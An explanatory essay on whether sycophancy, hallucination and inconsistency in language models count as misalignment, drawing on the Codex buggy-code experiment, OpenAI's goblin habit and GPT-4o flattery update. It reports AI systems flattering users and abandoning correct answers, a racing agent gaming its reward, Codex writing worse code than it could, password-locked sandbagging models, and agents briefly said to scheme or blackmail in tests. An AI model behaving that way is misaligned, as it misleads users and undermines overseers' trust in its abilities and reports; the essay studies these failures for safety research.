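# Whether Sycophancy, Hallucination and Inconsistency Count as Misalignment in Systems Without Goals

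## The three failures and the meanings of "misalignment"

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies sell these models as chatbots, writing aids and coding assistants, and the models fail in unintended ways. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Hallucination is a confident, plausible statement that is false or unsupported. Inconsistency is giving incompatible answers or taking incompatible actions on the same task across samples, wordings or contexts.

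AI safety researchers use the word "misalignment" for systems whose behaviour or aims depart from what people want of them. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) observed in *Alignment of Language Agents* that most discussion had until then assumed a system that acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. A chatbot that flatters users, invents facts and contradicts itself is a different sort of system and may have no goals. Much of the dispute over whether its failures count as misalignment comes from people meaning different things by the word.

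### How developers build a language model

Developers begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. In pre-training, the developers feed the network an immense amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model. Pre-training does not directly favour truth. True sentences are often likely sentences, but people also write down errors and guesses, and a network that predicts well reproduces those too where they are likely.

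Predicting text well requires other abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked multiplication accurately requires the method of multiplication, and continuing a story well requires some model of what its characters want. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if someone gives it the beginning of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets it fill in the Assistant's next line.

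Post-training turns this into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward signal, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people who rank several replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The finished model still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and usually picks among them partly at random, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

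### What the failures look like

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. The model correctly answers that it is not, because 7 times 13 is 91. The user replies, "I teach maths and I'm fairly sure it's prime." The model apologises and agrees that 91 is prime. This is sycophancy, and ignorance does not obviously explain it, since the model had just given the right answer.

For hallucination, suppose the user asks when a little-known Norwegian botanist was born, and the model replies "14 March 1831, in Bergen", although nothing in its training text gave a date. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, records a cruder, real case in which an early version of ChatGPT insisted that 47 is larger than 64.

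In an example of inconsistency, a tenant pastes a lease into a chat and asks the model, "Does this allow me to sublet?" The model says yes. In a new conversation, the tenant pastes in the same lease and asks, "Does this forbid me to sublet?" The model says yes again. At least one of the answers is wrong, but the tenant can't tell which from either answer alone.

These names describe outputs, and more than one can apply to the same output. The reversed answer about 91 is sycophantic, and it is also inconsistent because it contradicts what the model said a moment earlier.

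### Capability error, training artifact, misalignment

People explain such failures with one of three labels, often treating them as competing explanations. "Capability error" means that the system could not do what was wanted. "Training artifact" means that the behaviour came from some quirk of the training data or the reward. "Misalignment" describes how the system relates to what people want from it, and its exact meaning depends on the definition in use.

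Because these labels are answers to different questions, a failure can have two of them at once. Dung discusses an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The developers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found a spot where it could circle endlessly, crashing into another boat and a wall, and collect more points than by racing. The behaviour is an artifact of the reward, and Dung also counts it as misalignment. An artifact can also produce an incapacity. If the developers' text collection left out the botanist, the model cannot know the birthday.

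Kenton and colleagues use the general term "misspecification" for a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented in the data, the reward or the training procedure. They treat it as a source of misaligned behaviour, so calling a failure "only a training artifact", as people do, does not show that it isn't misalignment.

### The behavioural definition

Under the behavioural definition, a system is misaligned whenever it behaves in ways its designers or users do not want. Kenton and colleagues describe the corresponding research problem as making an agent "that behaves in accordance with what a human wants". The definition is easy to apply because it does not require any assumptions about the system's internal workings.

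*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "misalignment" in this broad sense. The study covered 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding agents, and counted as misalignment any observable breakdown that led the developer to correct the agent or push back. It found 16,118 well-supported episodes. In 17.82% of these, the agent had written code that was logically or syntactically wrong, so an ordinary bug counts as misalignment if the developer objects to it. The study also recorded the form of each breakdown separately from its cause, which limits the information lost by using such a broad definition. Readers can still tell a misread request from a failure to follow a clear one.

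Relying on complaints makes sycophancy hard to detect, because flattered users seldom object. Tang and colleagues say they exclude breakdowns that leave no trace in the conversation, as well as users' interests and values, which chat logs cannot reliably reveal. Both exclusions are sensible for studying coding sessions, but a study of sycophancy that made them would miss many cases. The behavioural definition itself does cover sycophancy, as long as "what people want" includes what is good for them and not only what pleases them at the time.

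Whether a system's behaviour counts as misaligned also depends on which situations one considers. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), calls a system "practically aligned" if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input it will in fact receive. A system could meet that standard by luck. For example, a model might be prone to inventing birthdays for obscure botanists but never do so because nobody asks about them.

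Dung objects to defining alignment by good behaviour. In one example, a rudimentary chess program loses to mediocre opponents although its designer wants it to play well. Intuitively, the program is trying to win and failing, so bad results do not show misalignment. Good results do not show alignment either, because a person under coercion may do exactly what the coercer wants without sharing any of the coercer's aims, and a designer might similarly keep a system in check without having aligned it. One can still stipulate the behavioural meaning, but Dung's cases show that the word will then group together things that call for different remedies.

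### The motivational definition

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 that an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about the operator's tastes, and still be aligned. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples for H, believing that H likes them, is aligned even though H prefers oranges. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

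The example depends on how we read "what H wants". The assistant must be trying to do what H wants under that description, whatever that turns out to be. Wanting the same things as H is not enough. This is a demanding requirement for a text predictor. According to Carlsmith, a machine would need something like a hypothesis about what the human wants and would have to act on that hypothesis.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained the proposal as dividing the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want into motivation and competence. Motivation means building a system that tries to do what people want, and competence means making it good enough to succeed. Shah favoured the division because a well-motivated system that blunders seems much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a capable one with bad motives. Wei Dai replied in the same discussion that it puts some urgent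 problems under "competence" and so makes them look unimportant. Christiano conceded that a definition should not be used to settle priorities in this way. The exchange partly explains why later arguments about labels have been heated, since calling hallucination a competence problem can sound like calling it minor.

The motivational definition is hard to apply. The model that gave way over the number 91 made an error of judgement if it was trying to tell the user the truth and took the user's confidence as evidence, but it was misaligned if it was trying to please. The transcript is the same in both cases. Asking the model would not help much because, as Kenton and colleagues note, nobody would know whether to trust the reply. They also leave open whether present systems have intentions at all. The training objective does not reveal the motive either. Christiano compares the case with humans,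 whom evolution optimised for reproductive success but who mostly do not try to maximise it.

### The interpretive definition

Dung keeps the idea of goals but requires much less for a system to have them. This less demanding notion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Frankish (2024) explains it in *What are large language models doing?*. To predict what a thing will do, one can apply the laws of physics to its parts, or assume that it will work as its makers designed it. One can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means crediting the thing with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on them. People playing against a chess computer do this when they assume that it wants to capture their bishop. On Dennett's view, if such predictions reliably succeed where the other methods are impractical,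 the system really does have those beliefs and desires, even if it contains no inner sentence reading "capture the bishop".

On this basis, Dung holds that a system has certain goals when attributing them to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour, and that it is misaligned when those goals differ from the ones its designers want it to have. The weak chess program is aligned on this view, because "it wants to win" is still the best explanation of its moves. For harder cases, Dung argues that if a lack of capability does not explain the bad output, the system must have been pursuing something else. Dung suggests that ChatGPT's goal is probably a mix of predicting the next token and maximising approval from human raters. Its designers wanted helpful, honest and harmless text, so Dung counts its confident falsehoods as misalignment.

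That conclusion depends heavily on which goal the interpreter attributes to the model. Frankish starts from the same theory but argues that language models have a single desire, to play what Frankish calls the chat game. Playing it means producing replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation, which include truthfulness. If that is right, a model that invents a birthday is playing the game badly, and its error is of the same kind as the chess program's blunders. Frankish accepts that several interpretations may fit the same system, but not that they are equally useful, and thinks the next-word reading would add almost nothing to a description of how the model was designed. Testing which reading better predicts the model's answers might settle the dispute, but on many everyday questions both will predict the same answer.

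Inconsistency poses a different problem for the theory. When Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 several questions about Balzac's marriage, its answers fit together as they would for someone who believed the wedding took place in Berdychiv. On another trial the model said Paris, which Frankish counts as a hallucination. Frankish adds that models also sometimes give inconsistent or incoherent responses, which "defy intentional interpretation". Where no set of beliefs and desires predicts the output, the interpretive definition provides no goal to compare with the designers' goal, so it can't be used to decide whether the model is misaligned.

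Two narrower definitions, a capability test and a knowledge-based definition, come up below with the cases that prompted them.

### A system that tries to do nothing

Dung's argument by elimination assumes that a capable system that does not do what its designers want must be pursuing something else, but it may not be pursuing anything. The motivational definition, as usually stated, is ambiguous about this case.

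Let W be whatever the operator wants done. "Misaligned" might mean that the system is trying to do something other than W, or only that it is not trying to do W. The two readings always agree for a system with exactly one goal, because if that goal is not W, the system is trying to do something else. They disagree about a system with no goals. Such a system is not trying to do anything other than W, so it is not misaligned on the first reading, but it is not trying to do W either, so it is misaligned on the second.

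Christiano's own words do not remove the ambiguity. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said of a system that "it's misaligned if it's not trying to do what we want it to do". Taken literally, this makes every goalless system misaligned. But Christiano's example is a system that wants paperclips where people want to flourish, which is clearly trying to do something else. Dung's article is ambiguous in the same way. Dung writes that an AI is misaligned if it "does not pursue the goals that its designers want it to ...", but the introduction describes misaligned systems as optimising for goals that conflict with important values.

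Both readings have awkward consequences. If not trying is enough, a pocket calculator is misaligned, since it tries to do nothing. If the system has to be trying to do something else, a goalless system could mislead any number of people without being misaligned. One could avoid both consequences by applying the word only to things that try, so that a goalless system is neither aligned nor misaligned. Christiano's 2018 text leaves room for this for very weak systems, such as an assistant that cannot even recognise its operator, and Shah thought it meaningless to ask whether a program that reads handwritten digits is "trying" to help. But both made the exception because such systems lack ability. Current language models follow complicated requests well, so if they lack goals, it is for some other reason.

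### What "lacking goals" can mean

The strongest claim is that a model has no goals of any kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or in another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings were coherent enough to predict 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then did writing tasks framed as competitions, with a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. A panel of other language models, which did not see the promise, preferred pieces written for a high-ranked outcome over pieces written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do good work raised the figure to 76.8%, which shows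 that the models were able to write better pieces and that the judges were able to recognize them.

The stated preferences, then, did not work as motives in these tasks, but the models may still have had others. A system that writes better when told to could well be described as having the goal of following instructions. Zhou and Ackerman also found that the models wrote worse when the prize was funding for something generally harmful, which looks like a response to the consequence itself.

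A weaker claim is that a model has goals but no stable ones. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar pairwise choices, sometimes on their own and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, the rates at which the models traded one outcome against another (for instance, how many lives in one region equal one in another) shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The broad order of the categories held, and the shifts followed a pattern. For example, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script. On either reading of "misaligned", such a system could be aligned in one task and misaligned in the next, so a single verdict on the model would be a mistake. A more modest explanation of the result is that a model drafting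 a Reddit post is just predicting what people on Reddit would write.

That is close to the last sense, in which a model has no goal beyond predicting text. Marks and colleagues describe a view on which the network is like an operating system, or a neutral simulator, and the Assistant is a character running inside it. The character can have goals, but the network has none of its own. If we call prediction the network's goal anyway, the network is always trying to do something other than what the operator wants, so it is misaligned on both readings even when it answers correctly. Misalignment in this sense can't be used to sort failures, because it applies equally to right answers and invented ones. It makes more sense to ask whether the Assistant character is portrayed as someone who wants to help or someone who wants to be liked.

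Not everyone accepts that training leaves the network without goals. LawZero, a research organisation that wants to build AI without drives of its own, argues in its essay *Goals Without Authors* that imitating purposeful human writing gives a model goals that nobody chose, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens them. It counts sycophancy among the results. Most of its evidence, though, concerns agents that schemed or resorted to blackmail in contrived tests, which only weakly supports the claim about sycophancy.

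Marks and colleagues also consider an intermediate possibility that fits sycophancy better. A model trained to keep users engaged might acquire a simple mechanism that switches between characters according to which one is holding the user's attention. The system as a whole would then steer towards engagement although none of the characters wanted it, and even a thorough examination of the Assistant's motives would miss the cause. Marks and colleagues do not think current evidence shows which of these possibilities is correct.

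## Codex: a model that writes worse code than it can

Codex, which OpenAI presented in 2021, was a language model for completing computer programs. A programmer typed the start of a file, often with a comment describing the next function, and the model wrote the rest. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) explain that they trained a GPT model further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Codex was still trained only to predict the next token, without the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. In an appendix, they ask whether such a model can be misaligned. Their answer is an early attempt to define misalignment in a testable way for a system whose intentions, if any, are unclear.

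### From intentions to abilities

Chen and colleagues began with the motivational definition but found it ambiguous for a model like Codex, because it is unclear how far such a model has "intent" or what that intent would be. Given Codex's training, they suspected it was better described as "trying" to continue the prompt in the manner of its training text than as "trying" to help.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions. A helpful programmer who takes over a file full of mistakes will write correct code. A system that writes a likely continuation will add more mistakes, because on GitHub bad code tends to follow bad code. Chen and colleagues expected the model to continue insecure or socially biased code in the same way, even if it could write something better. This interested them because they were looking for problems that greater ability would not fix and might make worse.

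Their informal definition is that a system is misaligned if there is a task X that we want it to do and it is "capable" of X but "chooses" not to do it. The appendix replaces both words in quotation marks with something that can be checked. A model is capable of X if it has the capacity to perform X, even a latent one that it does not normally show. Either of two findings is enough to establish this:

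- Someone can get the model to do X by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than pre-training used, by altering its internals ("model surgery"), or by some other technique that draws on abilities already in the model without adding new ones.
- The model can do another task, Y, and we know that it has to do X in order to do Y.

The model is then misaligned if it outputs B in some case where the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both (a) outputting A instead and (b) distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. "Capable" has the same meaning in both conditions, so the model only needs the latent capacity to draw the distinction, even if it does not draw it when it answers.

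These conditions are only sufficient, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned. Suppose a model would sabotage its user's program if it could, but writes such poor code that it never produces a working version of anything. It fails condition (a), but that doesn't make it aligned. The informal definition is stronger, because Chen and colleagues add that a system that fails for lack of ability is not misaligned, "just incompetent". The formal definition doesn't support that inference. They call the formal definition a first attempt and acknowledge in a footnote "various problems and subtleties" that they had no room to discuss.

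### The experiment

The experiment used 158 short problems, each with a description of a Python function and tests that a correct solution passes. For 30 of the problems, Chen and colleagues also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, one that often produces a wrong answer without an error message. One of these functions is supposed to list the planets between any two that the user names. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns an empty list for Earth and Mercury, because the code works only if the user names the inner planet first.

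They then gave Codex each of the 158 problems, either alone or after three solved examples whose solutions were all correct or all buggy. Some prompts also included an instruction, just before the new problem, to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. The bugs were in separate, finished functions, so the model did not have to repair or work around them.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones. Rohin Shah wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* that larger models are presumably better at picking up the correlation between earlier bugs and later ones. If so, larger models' better prediction was making their code worse after buggy examples.

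Chen and colleagues concluded that they had found misalignment. For condition (a), they noted that the model produced bugs less often after high-quality code, which showed that it could write better code than it did. For condition (b), they assumed that someone could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction to write correct code.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" applies its test for misalignment less strictly to a second finding. When asked for code that creates encryption keys, Codex models of all sizes often chose clearly insecure settings, such as keys shorter than 2048 bits, and the larger models were not reliably better. The paper takes this lack of improvement as a sign of an alignment problem, but a flat trend is not one of the test's conditions. The models may never have learned which settings are safe. Applying the test would require showing that the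 models could, for example, pick out the secure setting when asked.

### Misaligned or merely thrown off?

The most important doubt Chen and colleagues raise about their result is that it might be a failure of robustness. A model is robust if it keeps working when its input differs from its training data. Buggy examples might be so unusual that the model couldn't write good code after seeing them, even if it could after a clean prompt. Condition (a) would then fail.

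They reply that this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they designed the bugs to be common ones, such as single-character typos and off-by-one errors. This is plausible, but it depends on what the training data probably contained, and files with three wrong functions in a row may be rarer than files with one. Lightly fine-tuning the model on correct solutions that follow buggy ones would be a more direct check. If the model quickly learned to write good code after buggy code, it probably already had the ability.

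Later work strengthens this doubt. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a harder task, in which the model has to finish a function whose first half contains a potential bug. With the potential bug present, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from between 41.1% and 54.9%, depending on the model, to between 0.5% and 3.1%. The paper suggests that the models may overlook the potential bug and continue with a familiar pattern, or that they may notice it but be unable to work around it, because good code rarely contains examples of how to do so. The second explanation would make the failure a capability error, but it applies less well to Codex, which did not have to work around a bug.

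The fact that the gap grows with model size does not settle whether it is misalignment either. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) gave models Python programs in which the names of standard functions had swapped meanings. The models failed to write correct code, and some became more confident in their wrong predictions as they got larger. Hardly anyone writes programs like that, so a problem can also grow with model size when the inputs are unusual.

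### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model attempts 200 problems twice, once after three correct examples and once after three buggy ones.

| | Solved after buggy examples | Failed after buggy examples |
|---|---|---|
| Solved after correct examples | 74 | 46 |
| Failed after correct examples | 6 | 74 |

When given buggy examples, the model writes a broken function for 120 problems (46 + 74), and in each case the user would have preferred a working one.

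Condition (a) holds for 46 of the 120, because a different prompt produced a working function. For the remaining 74, nobody has shown that the model can do what the user wants, so the test is inconclusive.

For condition (b), researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on 300 short requests. Half come from people who want working code and half from teachers who want a broken function for a debugging exercise. The copy then sorts new requests correctly 97% of the time, so the condition holds, and the 46 failures count as misalignment. If the copy had done no better than guessing, the test would have been inconclusive for all 120.

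The model solved six problems only after buggy examples, which shows that luck also affects results. The net difference of 40 is therefore a safer estimate of the harm done by the bugs than 46.

Suppose that a year later someone finds a better prompt that lets the same model solve 30 of the 74 undecided problems. Misalignment would then account for 76 of the failures, even though the model has not changed.

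### How much training still reveals an ability?

The test permits fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, which is a loose limit. Codex's code training alone used 100 billion tokens. A thousandth of that is 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred books, and a model could learn a lot of new things from that much text. The test depends on the difference between what researchers call eliciting an ability the model already has and teaching it a new one, but Chen and colleagues gave no way to measure that difference.

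Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one. (Jan Leike is an author of both papers.) They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, since the model fails either way, and that more data can improve the results in both cases. Their measure is the amount of useful information that the model absorbs along the way. They show it *n* examples one at a time and, before each update, record its surprise at the right answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. The sum of these surprises is the description length, MDL. After training, they measure the average surprise on new examples, *L*. The information absorbed, or excess description length, is

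EDL = MDL − *n* × *L*

Suppose two models start with a surprise of 6 bits and end at 1 bit after ten examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example. Its surprises add up to 6 + 9 = 15 bits. Subtracting the 10 bits it would total at 1 bit per example, it has absorbed 5 bits. The second goes through 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, which adds up to 39, so it has absorbed 29. Their scores before and after are the same, but the first looks like it already had the ability and needed only a hint about which ability to use. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct responses. One example shows which kind of response the user wants.

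They also report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance turned a later task from teaching into eliciting, and cut the information required by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the difference between the two is real, but it is a difference of degree, so someone has to decide how many bits are too many to count as eliciting. The measure also depends on the training method and does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

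In many cases it is clear whether training elicited a skill or taught it. According to *Bits That Count*, eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and so few numbers can hardly contain a new skill. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from another model brought out substantial reasoning ability in the version of a model with 32 billion weights, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. If the solutions had taught the skill from scratch, the smaller versions would probably have learned more from them.

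Drawing out an ability is therefore fairly good evidence that the model had it, but failing to draw it out is much weaker evidence that it did not. Researchers have studied this by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the ability fully, but that fine-tuning may be unreliable where nobody can supply good ones. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning recovered little of some password-locked abilities that another method mostly recovered.

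Abilities can also stay hidden in models without passwords. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that people have sometimes found latent abilities in models long after their release. Beth Barnes, a co-author of the Codex paper, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that there was no great systematic way to be confident that some untried technique would not work much better. Barnes would find it more reassuring if even fine-tuning could not teach a model to make the decisions that a task clearly requires. Without such evidence, calling a mistake a "capability error" often means only that nobody has yet got the model to do better.

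The second way to establish a capability, by inference from a related task, has a similar weakness. A model could predict which of two functions will fail its tests by relying on untidy formatting, which often goes with careless code, rather than by understanding what each function does. Researchers can't be sure that a model used the capability in question unless they know something about how it did the related task.

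### Can the model tell what the user wants?

The Codex experiment supports condition (b) much less than condition (a). Chen and colleagues assumed that a lightly fine-tuned model could detect the instruction to write correct code, which is very likely true because the instruction is a fixed line of text. But detecting that line is only a small part of knowing what a user wants, and some prompts didn't include it. Nearly all programmers want working code, but a few want bugs, for instance to test a bug-finding tool, and three buggy functions in a row are some evidence that the user is one of them. The best evidence of misalignment comes from the prompts that combine buggy examples with the instruction, because they state what the user wants and the gap remained.

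Users also care about more than whether code works. Suppose a model can write a working function, but only in 400 lines that nobody could maintain, and the user would prefer a short function with a small bug that is easy to fix. If the model writes the short one, it has given the user the better option, even though it could have written working code. For the test to classify this case correctly, A has to be the output the user would prefer all things considered. This makes condition (a) harder to establish than it would be if passing tests were all that mattered.

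### Does every fixable fault become misalignment?

If light fine-tuning can fix a fault, the model was capable of better, and if the user's wish was plain, the model could probably tell what the user wanted. Most faults that developers remove after pre-training might then count as misalignment. Research on reinforcement learning gives this worry some support. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before such training but solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that, on factual questions, the training mostly made it easier to retrieve answers the model already gave with low probability.

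The worry has limits, because some training does add abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found true gains when pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. One success in many attempts also may not show an ability. Codex solved 28.8% of its benchmark problems with one attempt each and 72.3% with a hundred, but someone had to run tests to find out which attempts worked, and the model did not have that information when it wrote them. This weakens the argument that, because extra attempts add nothing to the model, Codex was capable of 72.3% and misaligned on the problems it solved only with more attempts.

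The test works less well for slips. A typist who writes "teh" can spell "the" and knows that the reader wants "the". Models choose tokens partly at random, so a model that solves a problem 99 times out of 100 will satisfy both conditions when it fails on the hundredth attempt. The definition requires only "some case" in which the model outputs B, so this one failure makes the model misaligned. The definition could instead require a consistent shortfall, which Codex did show, but the 2021 text does not.

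Chen and colleagues seem willing to count a broad range of failures as misalignment. In their view, a fully aligned model would "always write the best code it was capable of". This standard is coherent but very demanding, and a model can fall short of it in ways unrelated to the dangers that led them to study alignment.

### What each definition implies

Under the behavioural definition, Codex was misaligned whenever it wrote a bug that the programmer did not want, whether or not it could have done better. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* applies the word just as broadly, even to a model that misses the context and recommends walking to a car wash. Under this definition, the Codex experiment is unnecessary, since a single unwanted bug would have been enough to show misalignment.

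The motivational definition can be read in two ways, which give different verdicts on Codex. Shah wrote that the model "knows" how to do what we want but isn't "motivated" to do it. A commenter objected that this is intended behaviour for a model that simulates text, since its developers trained it to find the most likely continuation. Shah replied that what matters is whether it solves the user's problem, and that by the same reasoning agents that exploit a badly specified reward, such as the racing boat that circled for points, would not be misaligned either. Shah also explained that "not motivated" meant only that Codex was not motivated to help, not that it had some other motivation. So Codex is misaligned if lacking the right aim is enough. If misalignment requires a rival aim, the verdict depends on whether Codex tries to continue the text or merely does so.

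On the interpretive definition, the case for misalignment is stronger for Codex than for most chatbots. Codex writes bad code when its prompt contains bad code, which we would expect if its goal were to continue the text in kind, but not if its goal were to help the programmer. Dung argues similarly that chatbots can do better than their false answers suggest, and would presumably count continuing the text in kind as a wrong goal. Frankish could reply that Codex's behavior can be predicted from how the developers built it, so attributing a goal to it adds almost nothing. In that case, Codex has no goal to compare with the developers' goals.

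Under the capability test, bugs count as misalignment if they disappear when the examples are clean, provided that buggy examples don't simply confuse the model and that it could infer what the programmer wanted. The experiment doesn't show whether the bugs Codex wrote even after clean examples are misalignment.

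## Goblins and flattery: two ChatGPT habits traced to reward signals

Codex picked up its bugs from the text it learned to predict. OpenAI traced two later habits of its models largely to the reward signals it had used in reinforcement learning. An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from late 2025 the chatbot kept bringing up goblins. It is not obvious what justifies calling the flattery an alignment problem and the goblins a joke, as most people would, when the causes are so similar. The goblin habit is the simpler of the two cases.

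### How a playful style turned into goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the goblin habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and nobody found them especially alarming at the time.

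The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) telling the model to be a playful mentor and undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, making these about 78 times as common per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

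The system prompt only partly explained this, so OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the words with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

That still left the goblins in other replies unexplained, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. When it tracked both kinds of output over the course of training, mentions without the prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI thinks that the habit spread from one setting to the other and then fed on itself:

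1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often during training.
4. Developers use some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model then produces the tic even more readily.

This loop would explain why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. The mentions became rarer in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, made them more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction against goblins for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding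 agent.

The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy setting is mostly that two rates rose together, and a third factor could have raised both. Controlled experiments make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many other prompts, while models trained under some other prompts mostly did so only under the prompt used in training. The spread seemed to depend mainly on how far the training prompt moved the model's internal activity from its normal state. Across four trained behaviours, a larger distance went with a narrower spread, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

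The goblins are an almost purely accidental product of training. They came from something specific in the reward, not from a lack of ability, since the model can write sentences without them. Once we know this cause, attributing a goal to the model would add nothing to the explanation.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

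The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, such as fresher data and better use of memory. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and describes the resulting replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

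OpenAI's explanation of the flattery is less firm than its explanation of the goblins. The company calls its findings on the flattery an early assessment and does not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would have shown how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The update did well on the standard tests and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed this against the favourable results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

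### Do people's ratings teach flattery?

Researchers had suspected for years that training on human ratings would produce flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, a model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

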